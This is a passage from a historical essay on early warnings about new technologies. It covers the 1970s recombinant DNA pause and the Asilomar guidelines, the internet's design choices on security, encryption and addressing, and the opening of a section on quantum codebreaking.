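Biologists call such joined molecules recombinant DNA. Berg worked with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz wanted to put some of its genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) dates her project to December 1970 and the first safety objections to the following summer. On 28 June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object that if the bacteria infected a laboratory worker, they might carry tumour genes from person to person. Berg asked other scientists, found he could not rule this out, and dropped that part of the work.

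Laboratory habits made the danger more plausible. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection.

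The new ethics institutes had some contact with these scientists. In 1970 Berg had dinner with Leon Kass, a critic of the new biology, at the home of Maxine Singer, an NIH biologist whose husband was a trustee of the Hastings institute. Berg and Kass later wrote to each other about their discussion.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria. Boyer described it that June at a conference in New Hampshire, where a majority voted to tell the National Academy of Sciences about the hazards. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the conference, wrote that scientists might eventually create new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", and asked the Academy to set up a committee.

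Baltimore (2022), one of the biologists who took part, recalled that the Academy was slow to respond until Berg called a few people himself. Meanwhile, other laboratories were asking for the materials. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked that some of them were planning the kind of experiment he had given up two years earlier.

Berg, Cohen, Boyer, James Watson and seven colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in Science on 26 July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put genes from animal viruses into DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked NIH to form an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated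 risk" and that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile research.

Every laboratory complied with Berg's request, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Szilard had asked less of physicists in 1939, only that they withhold their results, and Joliot-Curie had refused. But Berg's request was easier to accept in other ways, because it covered a few types of experiment for less than a year and no war was approaching.

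### How the Asilomar scheme worked

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, including 21 from the press, in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (1975). Most of the others were scientists who did such research, planned to, or knew something relevant about its hazards. A few lawyers also spoke. One participant from outside science recalled in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that his task was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped.

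The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day, and the participants debated it section by section on the last morning, voting by show of hands. Watson, Cohen and Lederberg voted against it, but the great majority agreed that most research should resume under safeguards.

The main principle of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Scientists would combine physical barriers, such as sealed rooms, with biological ones, meaning bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

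| Estimated risk | Typical experiments | Physical barriers | Host organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining genes of microbes that already exchange them in nature | Ordinary practice in a hospital laboratory | Existing strains |
| Low | New combinations that seem no more harmful than the originals | Restricted access, safety cabinets | Existing strains until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Most work with genes from animal viruses, mammals or birds | Low air pressure, so that air flows inwards | Strains that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
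| High | Organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste | Rigorously tested weak strains |
| Too high | Genes from very dangerous germs, toxin genes, large batches of harmful products | None good enough yet | None good enough yet |

The reason for combining the two kinds of barrier is clearest as a multiplication:

chance of harm = chance of escape × chance of surviving outside × chance that a survivor causes harm

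Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organism escapes in one experiment out of 100, that a weakened strain survives one escape in 1,000, and that one survivor in ten causes harm. The chance of harm would then be one in a million per experiment. In 1975 nobody could estimate how likely a survivor was to cause harm, so the scientists concentrated on making escape and survival less likely. Multiplying the figures works only if the barriers fail independently, but a careless worker who let a culture escape might also have contaminated it with a hardier strain.

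Participants left some questions until later and expected to revise the scheme. They wanted strict rules at first, annual workshops to reconsider them, and research into how long bacteria from the laboratory survive outside it. They noted that molecular biologists did not usually do such research, but said somebody should do it before anyone used the technique on a large scale.

### The guidelines and the dispute in Cambridge

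An NIH committee took most of 1975 to turn the statement into detailed rules. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing, which many of the scientists resented, and released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

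At first the rules applied only to research that NIH paid for (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded. Companies had no legal duty to follow them but generally did, according to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015).

On the day Fredrickson released the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about banning all recombinant DNA research. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) notes that a ban would have stopped the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July the council asked for a temporary halt to the riskier experiments and then appointed a board of residents, mostly without scientific training, to study the question. The board recommended in January 1977 that research go ahead under slightly stricter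 rules than NIH's, and the council made those rules law the next month. After a few months of study, the residents had come to much the same view as the experts, although many scientists had feared that involving the public would lead to prohibition.

Scientists were also divided. Robert Sinsheimer of the California Institute of Technology had once called deliberate genetic change in humans one of the most important ideas in history. *Tinkering with genes* (Dixon, 1975) reported that by August 1975 he was warning that mankind "had not yet earned the right" to attempt genetic engineering. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided that the fears were groundless and called the critics "kooks" and "incompetents".

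Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. NIH also faced two lawsuits, which Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. In one, an environmental group tried to halt all recombinant research. In the other, the plaintiff tried to stop an experiment NIH had designed to measure the risk.

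### What the risk studies found

Evidence that the risk was small began to build up within a year of the guidelines. In June 1977 specialists in infection met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. The strain had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, and the specialists thought it very unlikely that anyone could accidentally turn it into an epidemic germ. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria carrying these genes would usually fail to make working proteins from them. In 1979 the NIH researchers Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin reported the results of the experiment that the lawsuit had failed to stop. They had put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, and mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected with the virus.

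Some of this knowledge was new, but some was already available in 1975. Fredrickson admitted that the biologists who wrote the rules should have brought in more experts on infection, who knew better how hard it is to make a germ that spreads. The first assessment was therefore worse than it had to be, even though several of the world's best molecular biologists helped write it.

NIH also took a long time to act on the evidence. The participants at Asilomar had called for continual revision, but NIH issued the guidelines without a procedure for revising them. According to Fredrickson, the guidelines needed changes within six months but barely changed for two and a half years, because every amendment had to go through hearings, environmental assessments and lawyers. The government published looser rules for comment in July 1978, and they took effect on 2 January 1979, a year and a half after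 the Falmouth workshop. The new rules exempted many experiments and lowered the containment required for others. NIH relaxed them further in the early 1980s.

### Patents, products and the framework of 1986

The organisers of Asilomar left most commercial questions off the programme, although some of the scientists already had commercial interests. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause that both men had called for. Boyer helped found Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. Stanford then asked the government to review its policy on such patents, which led to NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). By then universities and companies had been making plans for some time.

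The larger question, whether anyone could patent a living thing, went to the Supreme Court. Ananda Chakrabarty, who engineered microbes at General Electric, had bred a bacterium without recombinant DNA that could break down oil. In June 1980 the Court ruled by five votes to four that he could patent it. Opponents had submitted a brief about the dangers of genetic engineering, but the majority answered that judges could not weigh such arguments and that this was a job for Congress, which did not change the law.

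In October 1982 the Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin produced by bacteria, the first medicine made with recombinant DNA. Genentech had developed the insulin with the drug company Eli Lilly. The agency was well prepared for this decision because it had long experience of judging insulin and scientists had spent seven years studying the safety of the bacteria.

Releasing modified organisms outdoors was harder to judge. The 1976 guidelines had ruled it out for the time being. NIH later approved a field test of bacteria that might protect crops from frost, but a federal judge blocked it in 1984 because the agency had not properly studied the test's environmental effects. In June 1986 the White House published a general framework that divided the products of biotechnology among the agencies that already regulated food, drugs, pesticides and crops, rather than asking for a new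 law. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary in charge of NIH, had taken a similar approach in 1978, when he asked some of the same agencies to extend the guidelines to private companies. The first authorised outdoor test took place in April 1987.

| Analysis | Decision it bore on | Lead time | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollack's call to Berg, June 1971 | First foreign genes in bacteria, spring 1973 | 1 year 9 months | Berg stopped; Cohen and Boyer went ahead with other genes |
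| Berg's letter, July 1974 | Wide laboratory use under NIH rules, June 1976 | 1 year 11 months | Pause observed, containment adopted |
| Opponents' brief, winter 1979–80 | Chakrabarty ruling, June 1980 | About 6 months | Court left the matter to Congress |
| Asilomar statement, February 1975 | Approval of insulin, October 1982 | 7 years 8 months | Safety studies done first |
| Califano's request to agencies, December 1978 | Regulatory framework, June 1986 | 7 years 6 months | Similar approach |

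The 1960s warnings about altering people eventually proved useful. A presidential commission on medical ethics studied human gene therapy in 1982, and NIH had a review process for it by 1985, five years before the first approved trial. Martin Cline, an American doctor, had already tried gene therapy on two patients in Italy and Israel in 1980 without his university's permission, and NIH withdrew some of his funding.

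### The Soviet weapons programme

The organisers of Asilomar also excluded biological warfare from the agenda. Grace notes that one working group still warned about military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them. The Biological Weapons Convention already did. Britain had proposed it in 1968, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in April 1972. It bans weapons made from germs or toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so its drafters had covered genetically engineered weapons before anyone could make one.

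The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In about 1973, partly on the advice of the prominent biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, its leaders approved a large secret effort to use the new genetics. They ran much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat. Other countries learned the scale of the programme only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to it in 1992.

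The failure was one of uptake, since diplomats had seen the danger about five years before the Soviet decision and had written a suitable rule. But the convention provided no inspections, and many people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans were cheating. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus, and Vermeer quotes their view that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. A session on weapons there would probably have changed nothing in Moscow, where the leaders had already decided, but it might have made Western biologists less confident that they had dealt with the dangers of their field.

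### Timely caution or a narrow exercise?

Admirers of Asilomar point out that scientists raised the alarm about their own work, stopped, and resumed under rules they could loosen as they learned more. The pause delayed their work by months rather than years. Berg thought this early caution helped the technology succeed, and that openness earned scientists trust they would have lost if someone else had exposed the problem. The meeting also improved laboratory safety in general, which was worth doing whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous.

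The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, objected that participants considered mainly the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial use and misuse. Many also hoped to avoid legislation, which gave them a motive to reassure the public. Baltimore told Grace that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away because the existing ones kept them busy. On this evidence, Asilomar responded well to an immediate problem but did not try to plan for the technology's future.

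Assessments for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 were similarly mixed. *Money and murder*, an essay which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, credits the meeting with safety rules that are still in force and influenced other countries, but its subtitle refers to Asilomar's "dark side". Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg's reluctance to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out. About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025, and this time the organisers put biological weapons on the programme, along with newer worries such as mirror life.

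The danger turned out to be almost nonexistent, but that alone does not make the precautions a mistake. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known it was so small.

She also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. If organisms that cause stomach aches escaped about once a month, halving the number of escapes would halve the number of stomach aches. But if a single escape could destroy civilisation, the same precautions would delay the disaster by only about a month. The only part of the Asilomar scheme that would have helped against such a danger was the last row, the experiments that scientists agreed not to do at all. They kept that promise for a short list of experiments that few of them needed, and nobody knows whether they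 would have kept it for the whole field.

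## The internet, 1960 to 1998: warnings on file while the design settled

In 1975, the year of the Asilomar meeting, engineers at Stanford University tested the first version of the rules that computers still use to exchange data over the internet. Nobody called for a pause, because the network looked like a harmless experiment among colleagues. By then, RAND analysts had been writing about spies and wiretaps on computer networks for more than ten years. Some of the people in charge of the new network knew this work well, and one had helped oversee part of it.

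### Baran's encrypted network

Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, wanted American commanders to be able to talk to each other after a nuclear attack. The telephone system sent long-distance calls through a few switching centres, so an enemy could cut off surviving bases by destroying those centres. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) proposed joining each station to several neighbours. Computers would cut messages into blocks of a standard size and send each block along whatever route was still open. Baran simulated attacks on a network of 324 stations and found that about three times the minimum number of links needed to connect them would keep nearly all the surviving stations in touch. Engineers now call the blocks packets, and all internet traffic travels in them.

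Baran also planned to encrypt all the traffic, secret or not. A survey of Army officers had found that security was their most common complaint about communications. According to Keyed In's *Edges and Ends* (2022), a newsletter article on early network security, he would have encrypted the contents of a message from sender to recipient and used lighter encryption for the addressing information at each step. He expected some people with security clearances to be spies, so he aimed to make stealing information too expensive to be worthwhile.

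Baran admitted that no specialist in secret communications had reviewed his scheme, and he worried that few people understood both computers and telephone networks. The Air Force wanted to build the network, but the Pentagon planned to give the job to an agency that Baran thought lacked the skill. He advised against going ahead, and nobody built it.

### Ware and the open network

In April 1967, Willis Ware, a colleague of Baran's, presented a paper at a conference on computers that many people use at once from distant terminals. *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) listed the places where information could leak, from the telephone lines to the maintenance engineer. The armed forces could discipline their users, but Ware thought a commercial network could not rely on its users' goodwill. He also wrote that computer networks would "inevitably go international", and asked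 whether a foreign government might one day employ professionals to break into them. *System Implications of Information Privacy* (Petersen and Turn, 1967), presented in the same session, described countermeasures such as passwords that work only once.

Two months later the Pentagon asked its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) to set up a task force on protecting classified information in shared computers. Ware chaired it, and Lawrence Roberts, who was planning ARPA's network, the ARPANET, sat on the steering group. The task force's report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is dated 11 February, less than four months after the first ARPANET message.

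Ware's group thought that engineers could protect a closed system, in which people with clearances worked at guarded terminals on protected lines, but that no existing technology could protect an open one. They wanted designers to build in security "before the fact". The report was classified Confidential, although according to its cover note a good technical library held the same information. Ware (2000) recalled that it stayed classified for nine years, while Digital Trends' *This 1970 memo outlined every cybersecurity threat we face today* dates its release to 1975. RAND published an open edition in October 1979. Secrecy may have kept the report from many engineers, but not from ARPA, which had sponsored it.

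### Personal records and high-school intruders

Ware also wanted to limit what organisations did with the information they held. In 1970, in *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, he argued that safeguards should be in place before computerised files on individuals became widespread, and that government might have to impose them because the owners wanted to make a profit. He then chaired a federal committee whose report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, came out in July 1973. The committee proposed that nobody should keep a secret system of personal records, that people should be able to see and correct their own files, and that information collected for one purpose should not be used for another without consent.

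Congress wrote much of this into the Privacy Act of December 1974, but the act covers only federal agencies. In *Computer Privacy and Computer Security*, Ware (1974) had himself suggested one broad law for government and separate laws for companies as problems appeared. Congress passed some of these separate laws, such as one on video rentals, but it passed no general law for companies before the web became a mass medium. By then many businesses depended on collecting personal data.

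The ARPANET's users were also learning about intruders. In January 1972 some computer scientists met at the University of Colorado and debated whether the network should identify the person behind each incoming request. Peter Denning wanted to know who was logging in to his machines. He recalled in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) that most participants opposed the idea because they thought people had a right to be anonymous.

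Nearly two years later Bob Metcalfe, an engineer at Xerox, sent the network's users a one-page memo, *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973). He complained that people chose passwords such as their initials or their computer's name spelled backwards. Anyone who found the right telephone number could dial in without giving a name. In the weeks before the memo, intruders had crashed at least two major computers, and two high-school students in Los Angeles had obtained the most powerful password on another. Metcalfe suspected there were more break-ins than anyone knew about.

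### What the designers put first

By the early 1970s there were other networks besides the ARPANET, including some that used radio and satellites. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn worked out how to connect them, and Cerf recalls that the basic architecture took about six months (DARPA, 2025). The result was two protocols, or sets of rules. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries packets from one network to another, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) checks that they have all arrived and puts them in order.

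David Clark, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who helped to lead the work in the 1980s, later explained the reasoning. The main aim was to join up networks that already existed. Below that, Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, listed seven goals in order of importance:

1. Communication continues when networks or connecting machines fail.
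2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It accommodates many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Attaching a computer takes little effort.
7. Someone can account for the resources that people use.

Clark wrote that ranking the design goals differently would have produced "an entirely different network architecture". Designers of a network for businesses, for example, would have put accounting near the top.

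The first goal had the largest effect. When two computers exchange a file, something has to keep track of which packets have arrived. If a machine in the middle kept this record and then failed, the record would be lost. The designers gave the job to the two computers at the ends, so the record would be lost only if one of them failed, which would end the exchange anyway. Machines in the middle only had to pass packets along. This made the network robust and easy to extend, but it also required more trust in whatever computers people attached to it.

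Security is not on the list. In comments he added in 2013, Clark called this "somewhat odd" and noted that he had discussed failures without even hinting that somebody might cause them on purpose. He wrote the list years after the main decisions, so it is an imperfect record of what the designers thought in the 1970s. But when he drew up requirements for a new internet in about 2008, he put security first.

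### Why the internet had no encryption

Cerf has given several reasons for leaving encryption out. One is bad timing, as he told Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*. With the methods available in the early 1970s, two computers had to share a secret key before they could exchange a secret message. If every pair in a group of *n* computers has its own key, the total is:

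keys = *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

For each pair to share a secret key, a hundred computers need 4,950 keys, and 10,000 computers need about 50 million. An army can have a central office to distribute keys, but the internet was supposed to work without one. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution, public-key encryption. Each computer publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it, so 10,000 computers need only 10,000 pairs of keys. Three other researchers described a practical version in 1977, but Cerf and his colleagues did not want to wait and standardised their protocols in 1978.

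Cerf has also blamed secrecy. In the mid-1970s he was working on a secure network for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, and Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start* quotes him saying he "couldn't share that" with his friends. On another occasion he said he had expected the military to encrypt all the links.

These reasons are compatible but incomplete. Waters (1976), *Cryptology and Data Communications*, an unclassified MIT paper partly funded by ARPA, discussed a specific set of encryption protocols for computer networks, so engineers could have considered one before 1978. They had other reasons not to, since encryption was slow on the computers of the time and, as Keyed In points out, mattered little to the civilians who were building the ARPANET.

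The military also found its own solution. The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that engineers began designing an encryption system for the defence and intelligence agencies in 1973 and had it running by 1976. Their device sat between a sensitive computer and the ARPANET, so the network did not have to change. Yost's *Computer Security, Part 2* credits Fidler and a co-author with showing that this set a lasting pattern of adding encryption at the edge of networks. The Pentagon had more reason than any other customer to demand encryption for everyone, but this sensible arrangement probably removed its need to do so.

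The NSA did not want encryption to spread. Vermeer describes how it tried to persuade the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American academic research, to stop funding encryption research. When that failed, the agency tried to use arms export rules.

### The switch of 1983 and the shortage of addresses

ARPA told everyone on the ARPANET to change from the older protocols to TCP/IP by 1 January 1983. Only a few hundred computers had to be converted, and ARPA paid for the network. In 1982 it briefly blocked the old protocols to show that it was serious. Some sites were still months late, but the change worked. Later in 1983 the military, worried by the growing number of users, moved its own computers to a separate network.

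Few of the engineers thought they were making a permanent choice. Alex McKenzie, who worked for the company that built the ARPANET's equipment, told Xconomy that they regarded the network as a prototype and assumed that a later one would "learn from our mistakes and do things differently". They were leaving security to better-informed successors, but those successors connected more computers to the existing network instead of starting again.

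The numbering of computers shows how hard the design then became to change. Every packet carries the address of the computer it is going to. Cerf and his colleagues made addresses 32 bits long, which allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion. That was roughly one for each person alive in the late 1970s, which must have seemed plenty for an experiment. By the early 1990s engineers could see that addresses would run out. In December 1995 they published a replacement, IPv6, whose 128-bit addresses allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The last large blocks of old addresses did not go out to regional registries until February 2011.

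In 2026, more than thirty years after engineers published IPv6, only about half of Google's users reach it that way. A computer that has only a new address cannot talk directly to one that has only an old address, so anybody who adopts IPv6 usually has to keep the old system running too. Suppose a firm deals with ten others, and each has a 50 percent chance of being ready. The chance that all ten are ready, so that the firm can switch off the old system, is:

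0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about one in 1,000

Even if each of the ten had a 90 percent chance of being ready, all ten would be ready only 35 percent of the time. Network operators have found ways to let many devices share one old address. This costs money and makes some services harder to run, but each operator can do it alone. Nobody today has the authority that ARPA used in 1983 to set a date for the switch.

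Encryption was easier to add. In 1995 the browser company Netscape released a method of encrypting traffic between a browser and a website, and its successors now encrypt most web pages. A bank that adopted it protected its customers immediately, whatever other websites did. KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws* quotes Cerf's view that security is "retrofittable". He was not sure he would do things differently if he could start again, though Cloudmark's *Father of the Internet” wasn't thinking about attacks* reports that he would have included both public-key encryption and 128-digit addresses. Encryption still took more than twenty years to cover most of the web, and until then anyone with access to the lines could read much of the ordinary traffic.

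### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He seems to have wanted it to spread quietly, but it copied itself so often that machines slowed to a halt. A common estimate is that it reached 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet.

The worm exploited mistakes in two widely used programs. It also guessed passwords by trying each user's names, the account name spelled backwards, and a list of 432 common words. Metcalfe had complained about such passwords nearly fifteen years earlier. Encrypting the traffic would not have stopped the worm, because the weaknesses were in the connected computers, which the designers had chosen to trust.

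Clark was chairing a meeting of network engineers when he heard the news. He told Timberg (2015), in *A Flaw In The Design*, that the designers had known some people were untrustworthy but had thought they could keep such people out. That belief fits a network whose users mostly knew each other. By 1988 the network had grown about a hundredfold in five years.

Within weeks DARPA paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the Computer Emergency Response Team, whose permanent staff collected reports of attacks and helped people repair the damage. The NSA's computer security centre, where Morris's father was chief scientist, had existed since 1981 but worked mainly on products for the government. The civilian internet therefore got its first standing security body nearly six years after the switch to TCP/IP. The team could warn people about faulty programs, but it came too late to influence the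 internet's basic design.

### Business, speech and names

In the mid-1980s NSF began to pay for a fast national network, the NSFNET, which became the backbone of the internet. NSF restricted it to research and education. In March 1990 officials, academics and companies met at Harvard to discuss how to open it to businesses. In May 1993 NSF invited bids for a new arrangement in which private companies would carry the traffic, and it closed the backbone on 30 April 1995.

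A 1994 National Research Council report, which Vermeer describes as a blueprint for this change, covered prices, copyright, ethics and regulation. It was serious, organised analysis, but NSF had chosen its plan a year earlier. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

Lawyers and scholars had thought about online speech for longer. In 1983 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool argued in *Technologies of Freedom* that electronic networks should have the same protection as printed newspapers, and feared that governments would regulate them like broadcasters. But Congress acted because of a lawsuit. In May 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy was responsible for a customer's defamatory message, partly because the company removed some offensive messages. Another court had excused a rival that did not check what people posted. Companies therefore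 ran a greater legal risk if they tried to moderate their services.

Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote a short amendment to reverse the Prodigy ruling. It became law as Section 230 in February 1996, when about 40 million people used the internet. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what someone else posts there, and protects sites that remove material in good faith. Cox and Wyden dealt well with the problem they faced, but they did not consider companies that use computers to choose which of a billion people's messages each reader sees, because no such company existed.

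Even fewer people controlled the naming system. Until 1998 Jon Postel, an engineer at the University of Southern California, managed the internet's names and numbers under a government contract. In January of that year he asked the operators of several of the main directory computers to take their information from his machine instead of the government contractor's, and they did. A White House adviser made him reverse the change. The Commerce Department published a plan for a private body in June, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was formed on 30 September.

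### What people expected

People disagreed about how widely the network would be used. In *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had both run ARPA's computing office, predicted that people would form online communities around common interests, and asked whether being connected would be a privilege or a right. But Severo Ornstein, an engineer who helped build the ARPANET, said "I can't see what one would want such a thing for", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet*.

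Ware's 1967 question about conflict between states was answered in 1986, when the astronomer Clifford Stoll traced an intruder in a California laboratory's computers to a group in West Germany that was selling what it found to the Soviet Union. In 1993 two RAND analysts, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, published *Cyberwar Is Coming!* The paper appeared before most cyberattacks between states, but ten years after the internet's protocols were adopted.

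Early writing addressed market concentration less directly. In the 1960s Baran and others asked whether computing would become a utility like electricity, and whether governments would have to regulate it. By 1985 economists had shown how a product that becomes more useful as more people join can crowd out its rivals. Few people seem to have applied this to the internet before NSF handed over the backbone. Regulators who worried about monopoly mostly looked at the companies that owned the wires, but the most powerful firms later emerged in search and social networks.

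Researchers at Elon University in North Carolina have gathered more than 4,000 predictions about the internet from 1990 to 1995 in a collection called *Imagining the Internet*. The collection can show that a worry about privacy, crime or isolation was in print by a certain date, but not who listened or how good people were at forecasting. It includes only predictions that survived in print, and if just one in a hundred had come true by luck, there would still be forty impressive ones to quote. Metcalfe, who had been right about passwords in 1973, wrongly predicted in a December 1995 column that the internet would collapse the following year.

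| Analysis | Decision it bore on | Lead time | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baran on encrypting all traffic, August 1964 | Switch to TCP/IP, January 1983 | 18 years 5 months | Packets used, encryption left out |
| Ware on users and foreign governments, April 1967 | Switch to TCP/IP, January 1983 | 15 years 9 months | Little visible |
| Defense Science Board, February 1970 | Switch to TCP/IP, January 1983 | 12 years 11 months | Military traffic protected separately |
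| Metcalfe on intruders, December 1973 | Switch to TCP/IP, January 1983 | 9 years 1 month | Little visible |
| Report on personal records, July 1973 | Privacy Act, December 1974 | 1 year 5 months | Adopted for federal agencies |
| Harvard meeting, March 1990 | Plan to replace the backbone, May 1993 | 3 years 2 months | Similar approach |
| Pool on free speech, 1983 | Section 230, February 1996 | About 13 years | Indirect at most |
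| Commerce Department plan, June 1998 | ICANN, September 1998 | About 4 months | Adopted |

If the commitment to TCP/IP dates from 1978, when Cerf and his colleagues standardised it, the first four lead times are four or five years shorter but still long.

### Would earlier rules have been worse?

Many people who know this history think the designers were right to keep the network open and leave the rules until later. Vermeer suggests that the early internet may be a best case for government and business working together, because officials paid for the research and let others experiment. In Xconomy's article, the historian Janet Abbate contrasts the internet with the American telephone company AT&T, which took legal action to stop people attaching a plastic mouthpiece to their telephones. On the internet, anyone could connect a new machine or start a new service without asking permission.

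There is good evidence that early rules could have been bad. In 1988 the American government announced that its agencies would have to buy networks based on a rival to TCP/IP, a set of protocols that international committees had spent years planning. Universities and companies kept using TCP/IP because it already worked, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. The export controls on encryption also did lasting damage. Manufacturers built deliberately weak encryption into their products for foreign customers, and Vermeer notes that researchers were still finding security holes linked to this practice in 2023. Denning thinks that identifying users, as he proposed in 1972, would have prevented many attacks, but it would also have helped governments find their critics.

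Delay seems to have been wise for rules about what people could do online, since a committee in 1983 could hardly have written a sensible law on search engines. It was less wise for the parts of the design that every computer had to share, because engineers were settling those whether or not anybody had thought them through. The internet, which people praise for its freedom, got its common protocol through a compulsory government deadline.

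Engineers could have chosen longer addresses as a precaution against misjudging the network's size, without foreseeing the web, but every packet would have been larger. Clark gives 40 bytes as the typical length of the header, the part of a packet that carries the addresses and other instructions. Two addresses of 128 bits instead of 32 would have added 24 bytes. On a packet carrying 1,000 bytes of data, the header would have grown from 4 percent of the data to about 6 percent. But when somebody typed a single character to a distant computer, the whole packet would have grown from 41 bytes to 65, on lines that were slow and expensive. Engineers who expected to replace the network within a few years had little reason to accept that increase.

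## Long-warned risks since 1994: quantum codebreaking, edited embryos and mirror life

Web browsers began encrypting traffic in 1995, a few months after the mathematician Peter Shor of Bell Labs showed how a quantum computer could break the kind of encryption they relied on. Nobody had a quantum computer of useful size, so engineers had decades to prepare a replacement.

Biologists have published early warnings too. In 2015 they agreed that nobody should yet create children from edited embryos. In 2024 a group warned against mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Each warning came before the harm it described, but the results so far have been very different.

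### How a quantum computer would break encryption

RSA, the best-known form of public-key encryption, works because multiplying is much easier than factoring. A website multiplies two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long, and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it takes the primes. No published method lets an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time.

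Shor replaced the search for factors with a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one can start with 2, keep doubling, and divide each result by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, so the starting number is raised to the power of two, which gives 4. The numbers just below and above 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the two neighbours usually only share a factor with the number being factored, but computers find shared factors quickly. Some starting numbers fail and have to be replaced with others.

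For a real RSA key, the pattern can be too long for an ordinary computer to count its steps. A quantum computer can hold all the steps in one combined state. The wrong lengths then cancel out, as overlapping waves can, and the right one becomes easy to measure. A similar method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main kind of public-key encryption. Neither method breaks ciphers in which both sides already share a secret key.

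The computer would have to be far larger than any that exists. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common size of RSA key in eight hours would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney used better methods to reduce the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week, without assuming better hardware.

### From Shor's paper to a standard

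Companies still built online commerce on RSA after Shor's paper, and they were probably right to, because they had no tested alternative and customers needed protection from ordinary thieves. But few people worked on a replacement at first. Researchers held the first conference on post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, in Leuven, Belgium, in May 2006.

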